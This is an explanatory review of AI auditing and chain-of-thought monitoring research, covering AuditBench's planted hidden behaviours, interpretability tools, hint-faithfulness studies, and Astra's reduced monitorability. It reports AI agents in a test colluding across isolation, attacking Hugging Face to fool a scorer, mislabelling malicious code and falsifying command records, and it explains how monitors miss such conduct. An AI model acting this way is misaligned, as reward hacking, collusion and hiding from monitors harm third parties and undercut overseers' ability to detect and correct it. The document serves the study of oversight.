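Some auditing tools return only text that the model writes under unusual conditions. Others use its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). Several of these tools appear in the studies below:

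- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features and returns a label for each, such as "criticism of governmental systems".
- An activation oracle is a second language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.
- A natural-language autoencoder returns a free description of an activation, without needing a question.
- The logit lens returns the words that a middle layer of the network already favours.
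- Steering shifts the activations in a chosen direction, for instance towards honesty, and returns the response that the model then gives.

The first four only read the model's internals, while steering alters them.

Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so researchers have to judge descriptions of it indirectly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* counts a description as good if a second copy of the model can rebuild the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the method to model audits and reports that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training. But a successful reconstruction shows only that the description carries information about the activation, not that what it mentions caused the model's behaviour.

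In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracles on simpler tasks, including answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and guessing the words before or after a passage. They then tested the oracles on models with secrets, twenty of which had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the text the model was processing, so the oracle had to get it from the activations. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On models that followed a concealed instruction, it scored 59% against 52%.

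These are real gains, but 21% is still low. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even with little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't easily tell the correct answers from the roughly four in five that are wrong.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AuditBench is the largest auditing game in these studies. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another writes programs that pass tests by hardcoding the expected answers. Others flatter users, promote themselves, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

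Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Each model learned its behaviour either from conversations that demonstrated it or from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Models trained in either way often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to admit it. The milder form of this training had them imitate conversations without admissions, and the stricter form also used admissions as examples of what to avoid.

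The investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its instructions. In most conditions it also had one of 12 other tools. It wrote up to a fixed length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each pairing of model and tool, which gave 896 runs per tool.

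| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, from many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Responses that start with chosen words, from many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing program, Petri, had held with the model | 30.9% |
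| Responses steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded in about a third of runs, because some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The best tools returned only text. They helped when an auxiliary model generated many varied prompts, but not when the agent had to think of the prompts itself.

The five tools that read or alter the model's internals helped on only one of the four kinds of model.

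| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admissions | Average effect of tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

The average for the easiest models understates how well some of the tools did, because it includes steering towards honesty, which scored 11 points below chat alone on these models. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and another form of steering did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

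Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the easier models, all with the milder training. They repeatedly adjusted each tool to make its output more informative about those models' behaviours. This may partly explain why some of the tools did poorly on models with the stricter training.

The percentages also don't account for false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the nine wrong guesses in a successful run carried no penalty. An agent that had never spoken to the model could succeed in some runs by listing ten common faults, including flattery. The comparison between tools is more reliable than the absolute numbers because the same rules applied to every tool. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses, even if nothing was wrong with the model.

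### Why useful evidence doesn't always help the auditor

A sparse autoencoder helped the agent greatly in one case, where a model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The tool returned features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

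A useful explanation should suggest questions that the agent would not otherwise have asked, as this one did. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case as an illustration from 672 combinations of model and tool, and the model was one of the 12 they had used to develop the tools. Other tools also did better on it. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 runs with each of two tools with automatic prompts.

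In other cases, the agent failed even though a tool returned relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

Agents often underuse tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs where they could ask for continuations of raw text, they never did. In models trained on documents, a version of this tool with automatic prompts reliably revealed certain behaviours, but agents that had to write their own prompts found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Automatic prompts solve this problem because the agent doesn't have to decide to use the tool or work out what to ask.

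Tools can also distract an agent from things it would have found anyway. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with summaries from Petri found that a model deferred to users even when the users were wrong, compared with 17 runs for agents with only chat. But they found another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with only chat. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised. Steering towards honesty did more damage because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agents wasted effort on these admissions, which were highly plausible explanations with no fidelity.

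The remaining cause is that agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was faking its solutions. Agents also failed in this way when the evidence was in plain English. Petri's summaries described how one model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents took this for flattery.

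A more accurate tool would help with false admissions, but not when the investigator ignores the tool or misreads its output. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better on all three problems, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect for unused tools. The ranking of tools could therefore change with the investigator, just as the uplift from written explanations changed when Hong and Roth changed the reader.

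### The traces that planting leaves

These results would mean less for real audits if planting a behaviour made it unusually easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues investigated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran both versions on ordinary web text unrelated to the subject, subtracted one version's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions.

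When Minder and colleagues converted the average difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the subject of the training. If training on baking only affected how a model talks about cakes, few of those words should relate to baking. When the researchers added the difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text much like its training data, whatever the prompt was about.

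They gave these results to an investigator agent, along with five chances to question the model. The agent identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of 33 models, and for 82% when it couldn't ask any questions. Agents that could only chat with the model did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the differences was much less successful with details, earning a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agents.

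Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cakes in every context. To test this, they removed the trace from three models. All three got worse at predicting their narrow training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace had been a constant bias. Ordinary training for chat, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

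The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. A developer may have one, but an outside auditor often won't. The method also can't show whether the sparse autoencoders and oracles in AuditBench benefited from the same traces, because those tools are applied to a single model without comparing it with another. Still, its results fit the pattern in AuditBench, where models trained on documents were the easiest to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that faults that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

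Researchers can try to make planted behaviours more realistic by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues used as much unrelated text as text that planted the behaviour, their agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject of the planted behaviour. In one model, the unrelated text also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil, so the agents may have done worse partly because the behaviour was planted less successfully.

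Szablewski and colleagues therefore compared models that showed a behaviour about equally often. They used seven training methods to give small language models three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect on how easy the behaviour was to read. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the behaviour was clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and about equally easy in four.

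How the model learned the behaviour made a bigger difference. Behaviours that Szablewski and colleagues worked into a model's original training were often among the hardest to identify, as were behaviours that a model learned by imitating the answers of another model that already had them. Activation oracles identified 16.3% of the imitated behaviours, compared with 41.1% of behaviours trained in directly. The researchers think imitation avoids the unnatural style of specially written training data.

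The models had only about a billion parameters, and nobody knows which training method best resembles the way real faults arise. Still, a tool can work on one model and fail on another that behaves the same way. A tool that succeeds on models from a single training recipe may therefore be detecting the recipe rather than the hidden behaviour. This is a good reason to test tools on several recipes, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with four.

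### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and changes the prompt to find out what caused it. In one example, a model explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and got the range of its output wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The model had apparently assumed a range from the original names without working through the arithmetic.

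CHIVE works in four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. Another model reads the responses and flags behaviour that is unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

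Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on the explanations, because even a convincing explanation may miss part of the cause. Each claim in the test states that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. The gap between these thresholds makes it unlikely that chance variation among 30 responses would put a claim in the wrong category.

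They also removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur when an agent repeated the edit. With Gemma 3 as the target model, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 1,294 final claims, about half of which were true.

The reader was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It received the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also query an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either Gemma 3 or the smaller Qwen3-8B.

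Karvonen and colleagues varied the experiment in several ways to look for a benefit, but no version showed any uplift. They replaced the reader with models from OpenAI and Google, allowed two or ten consultations instead of five, and varied how many tokens the reader could inspect at a time. They had another model improve the instructions for each tool overnight. They also tested a target model that reasons before answering and repeated the analysis without filtering the claims. On Gemma 3, when they varied the number of consultations and tokens, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero.

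The tools' output changed the reader's answers. Sometimes it improved them, as when a tool revealed that the target model had memorised an association. In other cases it misled the reader, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

This may be because the natural-language autoencoder's output nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the output included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. In the function example, a reader might learn that the model was representing parameter names and numerical ranges, but both are already visible in the conversation, and neither shows that the names caused the mistake.

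#### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as data to train models to predict how a change to the prompt would affect the models' own answers. The models improved substantially, including on types of prompt they had not trained on, and became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. When two models trained on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training therefore seems to have taught them general patterns of behaviour, and there is no sign that they drew on special access to their own internals.

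Training models to write open explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong readers, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. Testing the explanations only on weak readers would not have revealed this problem.

### How far the results conflict

In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Tools that use internals helped on average only with models that had learned from documents with the milder training. On the other three kinds, their average benefit was close to zero or negative. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their own result with auditing games, where they say the same kinds of tool clearly helped, but this overstates the benefit in AuditBench. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, and the main question is why some tools helped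 on the easiest models.

One explanation is that those models contained something that stood out. In the AI regulation case, the features came from general questions that did not concern a particular law, so a cluster of features about government was a clue. In CHIVE, the cause was always part of the prompt, so nothing looked out of place. The readable traces that Minder and colleagues found make this explanation credible, though nobody has shown that those traces account for the gains in AuditBench.

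The studies also gave their auditors different tasks. An AuditBench agent started out knowing nothing about the behaviour, so even a vague hint could be valuable. CHIVE's reader had the whole conversation and a claim that named a behaviour and a possible cause, so the tools could only help it decide whether the claim was true. That made it harder for a tool to be useful, because the reader already had much of what a tool could reveal.

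Another difference is that AuditBench's agents could follow up on a tool's output, while CHIVE's reader could not run experiments. An AuditBench agent found the bias against regulation by asking questions about a subject that the sparse autoencoder had suggested. CHIVE's lack of uplift therefore doesn't show that the tools would be useless to an auditor who can test the ideas they suggest. A fairer comparison would let auditors with and without a tool run experiments, and count how many experiments each group needs to reach the right explanation.

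Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors most need help with generating ideas. They expect a strong language model to guess the approximate cause of nearly any odd behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. That may be right once someone has noticed the behaviour, but finding it is also hard. In AuditBench, agents whose only tool was chat failed in nearly two thirds of runs, despite having ten guesses. An audit for wrong goals may have to start before anyone has seen the agent do anything odd.

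A misgeneralised goal would not closely resemble the faults in either study. An agent acquires it during its main training, so it may not leave the kind of trace that a narrow later stage of training does, and it isn't a reaction to one phrase in a prompt. A CoinRun agent runs right on every level, and a description of its activations might mention the coin, the wall and movement without identifying which one matters. These tools would probably be worse at exposing such a goal than their success on planted behaviours suggests, and CHIVE provides little evidence about whether they could help someone think of testing the agent by moving the coin.

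### Audits of released models

Companies already audit models that people use. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, self-preservation, support for human misuse and other tendencies they had chosen beforehand (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Such tests can show that a model behaves badly in the chosen situations, but they can't show what share of its faults they found, because nobody knows how many they missed.

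Investigator agents can search more widely. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent found behaviours that the company later described in its published assessment of Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations drifted towards. Others can check such a finding by holding similar conversations and reading the model's replies.

Tools that read a model's internals are harder to check in this way. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used such tools for questions such as whether a model had recognised that it was being tested but not mentioned it. A transcript cannot settle that question, and Anthropic mostly hedges in the assessments about how far to trust the tools. An auditor could still use a tool's reading to predict, for example, that the model will behave differently without signs of a test, and then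 remove those signs to check the prediction.

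## Written reasoning as an explanation of what an agent is doing

Most current agents are built on language models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they give an answer, run a command or edit a file. This text, called the chain of thought, is probably the explanation people use most on current agents, because it already exists and reads like a person thinking aloud. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use language models to monitor what agents do. METR suggests that giving these monitors an agent's chain of thought may help them notice cheating or hidden goals.

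A saliency map is usually calculated separately after the decision, whereas chain of thought is part of how the model reaches its decision, because each new word depends on the words it has already written. The model can still write down one reason and act on another, and the text may be just as plausible when it does.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

The basic test gives two monitors the same set of agent runs, some with misconduct and some without. One monitor sees only the actions, while the other also sees the reasoning. Each gives every run a suspicion score. Researchers then set the two thresholds so that both monitors flag the same share of sound runs, say 1%, and compare hit rates:

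uplift = hit rate with reasoning − hit rate without reasoning, at the same false alarm rate

Researchers don't always fix the false alarm rate. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, combine the two rates into a single score:

G-mean = √(hit rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

A monitor that flags everything has a G-mean of zero, and so does one that flags nothing. However, a monitor's G-mean can still rise just because it flags more cases. In the earlier example, the alarming explanation raised G-mean from 63% with no explanation to 65%, although it slightly lowered d′.

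*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines uplift as the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the reasoning, minus that of the best possible monitor with only the prompt. This baseline leaves out the agent's actions, which may reveal some of the same information as the reasoning. A developer who already records every action needs to know what the reasoning adds to that record. The paper also distinguishes ideal monitors from practical ones, which may miss information that is there.

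In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only a model's actions did much worse than monitors that saw its reasoning. The paper studies looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next word. With one small model, the action-only monitors also lost more accuracy on some tasks as the number of loops rose. In several examples, the model's final answers had become shorter and no longer explained how it used a hint in the prompt, although its reasoning still did. These examples were hand-picked, and the paper does not present them as evidence of deliberate concealment. They show that the advantage of reading the reasoning depends partly on how much the agent explains in its answer.

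Hase and Potts list *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) among the studies of whether monitors can catch reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI has since built for this purpose. Some tests change the prompt and check whether a monitor can detect the effect on the answer. Others concern how the model reached its answer, or some property of the result, for instance on coding tasks that are impossible to complete.

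### Complete reasoning and revealing reasoning

People often ask whether a chain of thought is "faithful", meaning that it mentions everything that influenced the answer, when they want to know whether it would expose misconduct. That depends on whether the text reveals enough for a monitor to notice a problem, which Guan and colleagues call monitorability. They care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability.

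Their example is a model doing long multiplication. The model knows that 2 × 2 = 4 and doesn't write this step down, so the text is an incomplete account of the calculation, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. An agent's reasoning could likewise leave out a great deal and still contain a plain statement that the agent is going to fake a test result.

A text could also contain every relevant fact in a form the monitor can't understand. Guan and colleagues therefore separate failures of faithfulness, where the information is missing, from failures of legibility, where it is present but unreadable.

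A monitor could miss a misgeneralised goal even if the agent's written reasoning is accurate and readable. On a CoinRun training level, an agent whose goal is to run right and one whose goal is to reach the coin could both write "there's a saw ahead, so I'll jump, then keep going right". The text would reveal the wrong goal only if the agent also wrote why it was going right.

### Planted hints

To test whether reasoning mentions what influenced an answer, researchers need an influence they know about. They usually add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and compare the model's answers with and without it. A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint's influence if the hint changed the answer, and shouldn't claim any influence if it didn't. This is a simple case of the prompt edits in the CHIVE experiments, except that the researchers add the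 cause themselves.

Hase and Potts used questions with two possible answers. One monitor received the question with a hint, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicted what the model would answer without the hint. A second monitor made the same prediction without the reasoning. The hints they used in training changed 35% of one model's answers to general knowledge questions, and a separate set kept for testing changed 16%.

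One question asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for breakfast. The model answered yes, but it answered no when given a hint, the user's remark that the answer was probably no. Its reasoning for the second answer gave moral grounds, describing the offence as minor. Hase and Potts write that this reasoning did not mention the user's opinion, but the text they print mentions it in passing, without any sign that it decided the answer. A test that only searched the text for the hint would have passed this reasoning.

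#### Training a model to acknowledge the hint

Hase and Potts then trained models to write more informative reasoning. If the monitor's prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, trying up to ten times until the monitor predicted correctly. Training then made the successful version more likely and the original less likely. The method doesn't discourage the model from following hints. After training, the model still answered no to the doughnut question, but it wrote that yes was the usual judgement and that it was adjusting its answer to match the user's view.

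On a set of logic questions, the monitor's hit rate rose from 12% to 87%, while its false alarm rate stayed below 3%. The model was therefore not attributing every answer to the hint. A monitor that could not see the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. Asking for better explanations was much less effective than training. Even the best instructions left one model's G-mean 25 points below what training achieved, and longer reasoning improved a second model only a little.

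The gains were much smaller without a planted hint. Hase and Potts had a language model write variants of the questions, for example by asking for the least instead of the most, and the monitor had to predict the answers to those variants. The main gains they report are 35 percentage points with hints and 2 with the variants.

Even the 2 points overstate what the reasoning contributed on some datasets. On the logic questions, the reasoning improved the monitor's predictions by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 after. On questions about justice, the benefit rose from 1.5 to 3 points. On two other sets, the monitor improved because the model's answers became more consistent, and on the general knowledge questions it didn't improve at all. A benefit of two or three points is small given that Hase and Potts deliberately kept variants where the monitor and the model disagreed about the right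 answer, which should have made the monitor need the model's reasoning.

A planted hint is probably easier to report because it is a single item in the prompt that the model can acknowledge in one sentence. A model's tendency to answer a whole family of questions in a certain way isn't tied to any one item it could name. A wrong goal learned in training is more like this tendency than like a hint. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of training, so learning to acknowledge hints doesn't teach a model to explain itself in general.

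The method had trouble even with some hints, namely those that argued against an answer, for instance by marking it as incorrect in a comment. The G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts call their hints somewhat artificial and recommend them for testing fidelity, not for estimating how well monitors would catch real misconduct.

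#### Hints that have no effect

A planted-hint test can also go wrong if the hint didn't influence the model. Guan and colleagues sample 30 answers with the change to the prompt and 30 without it, and estimate the effect as

effect = rate of the behaviour with the change − rate without it

They used to keep every question where this estimate was above zero. When the change has no effect, the estimate will still be positive about half the time by chance. Those questions then count as misses for the monitor, even though there was no influence to detect.

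Keeping only large estimates doesn't fully solve this, because the questions that pass are often the ones where chance inflated the estimate. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question qualifies and the rest to calculate the score. This changed their reading of one training run, in which monitorability had seemed to fall on a test of deliberate underperformance. Later in the run, the model had mostly stopped underperforming in response to the prompt, so a monitor had little left to detect. Under the new rule, those results are too unreliable to report.

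### When an agent has to write things down

Even incomplete written reasoning may expose serious misconduct. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so if a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to put intermediate results into the text and build on them. An agent that needs a long plan to do harm would then have to write down at least part of the plan. Hase and Potts cite a paper on this point by Emmons and colleagues, *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*.

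The argument supports monitoring only under certain conditions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in the text in a readable form. A model could fail this condition by reasoning illegibly or by not writing the reasoning down. Looped models can do more computation between words, so they should be able to handle harder tasks before they need to write out their reasoning.

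The argument is strongest for complicated schemes and weak for simple bad habits, because many harmful actions don't need much reasoning. An agent hardly needs a plan to delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. A misgeneralised goal needn't require extra reasoning either, since running past a coin is no harder than stopping for it.

The same paper proposes measuring whether a person could read the reasoning, as a lower bound on how well monitors in general could read it. This is a sensible early warning, provided programs can follow whatever people can. It doesn't measure uplift, because a person can find a text clear and still overlook the misconduct in it.

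### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

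The agents' written reasoning suggested to METR that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone who saw only the attack would probably guess that they wanted to steal the answers. METR had AI analysts label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
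|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons overlap so much that these counts barely distinguish them. When the analysts assigned each agent one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR considers these two motives often hard to tell apart.

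Other evidence supports METR's reading. Agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up their main message board, and more than two days before the attack, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags at once and received full marks. Their long effort to deceive the scorer makes sense only given this false belief.

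The reasoning shows the belief clearly, but so do some of the agents' messages to one another. A monitor that read only the messages might have reached the same conclusion. METR didn't compare monitoring with and without the reasoning, so it's unclear from this case how much the reasoning added.

The obvious way to test this explanation would be to tell the agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If the false belief caused their behavior, they should then submit the flag and stop. METR couldn't run this test on the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

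Wanting a high score doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and help only the others. Several of them wrote that their own score was probably lost already, which makes the sacrifice look smaller. Another agent removed its experiment just before submitting, after reasoning that the risk to its own result was too high. "It wants to pass the test" and "it wants to help the group" each fit part of the behaviour, and METR's counts of motives don't show how an agent would choose between the two goals.

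The misconduct was easier to detect than to explain. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and one justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". The evidence on concealment is less clear. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, yet one agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with the harmless-sounding phrase "isolated diagnostics". In that case the action looks more deceptive than the reasoning METR found, so a monitor should check actions even when it can read the agent's reasoning.

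#### How reliable was the reading?

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. METR did not have time to inspect the motive labels in detail. It found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, the first Sol agent to describe the "isolated diagnostics" change did not make clear that it was malicious. A second suggested that this description might be too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

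Sol also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis but couldn't rule this out. The findings on motive therefore depend on whether the agents' reasoning was accurate and whether another model interpreted it fairly.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their commands, though METR saw only small, obvious tests of this. The agents seemed uninterested in changing their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because training had not rewarded the model for making it look good.

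### GPT-6 Astra

How much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning can change from one model to the next. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning.

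OpenAI stresses that its concern about evasion rests largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports the decrease on the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial" and finding it across most output lengths.

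OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning. It still concludes that it needs auditing techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought.

The safety overview also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Lower monitorability makes this result harder to interpret if the monitor relied on the models' reasoning. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 cases from the first and 40 from the second. The second model gets half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra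 respects its limits more often, so the improvement may well be real. To find out how much of the drop in flags reflects better behaviour, OpenAI would need to know what share of each model's misbehaviour the monitor catches. It could estimate this on tasks where it had established by other means whether the model misbehaved.
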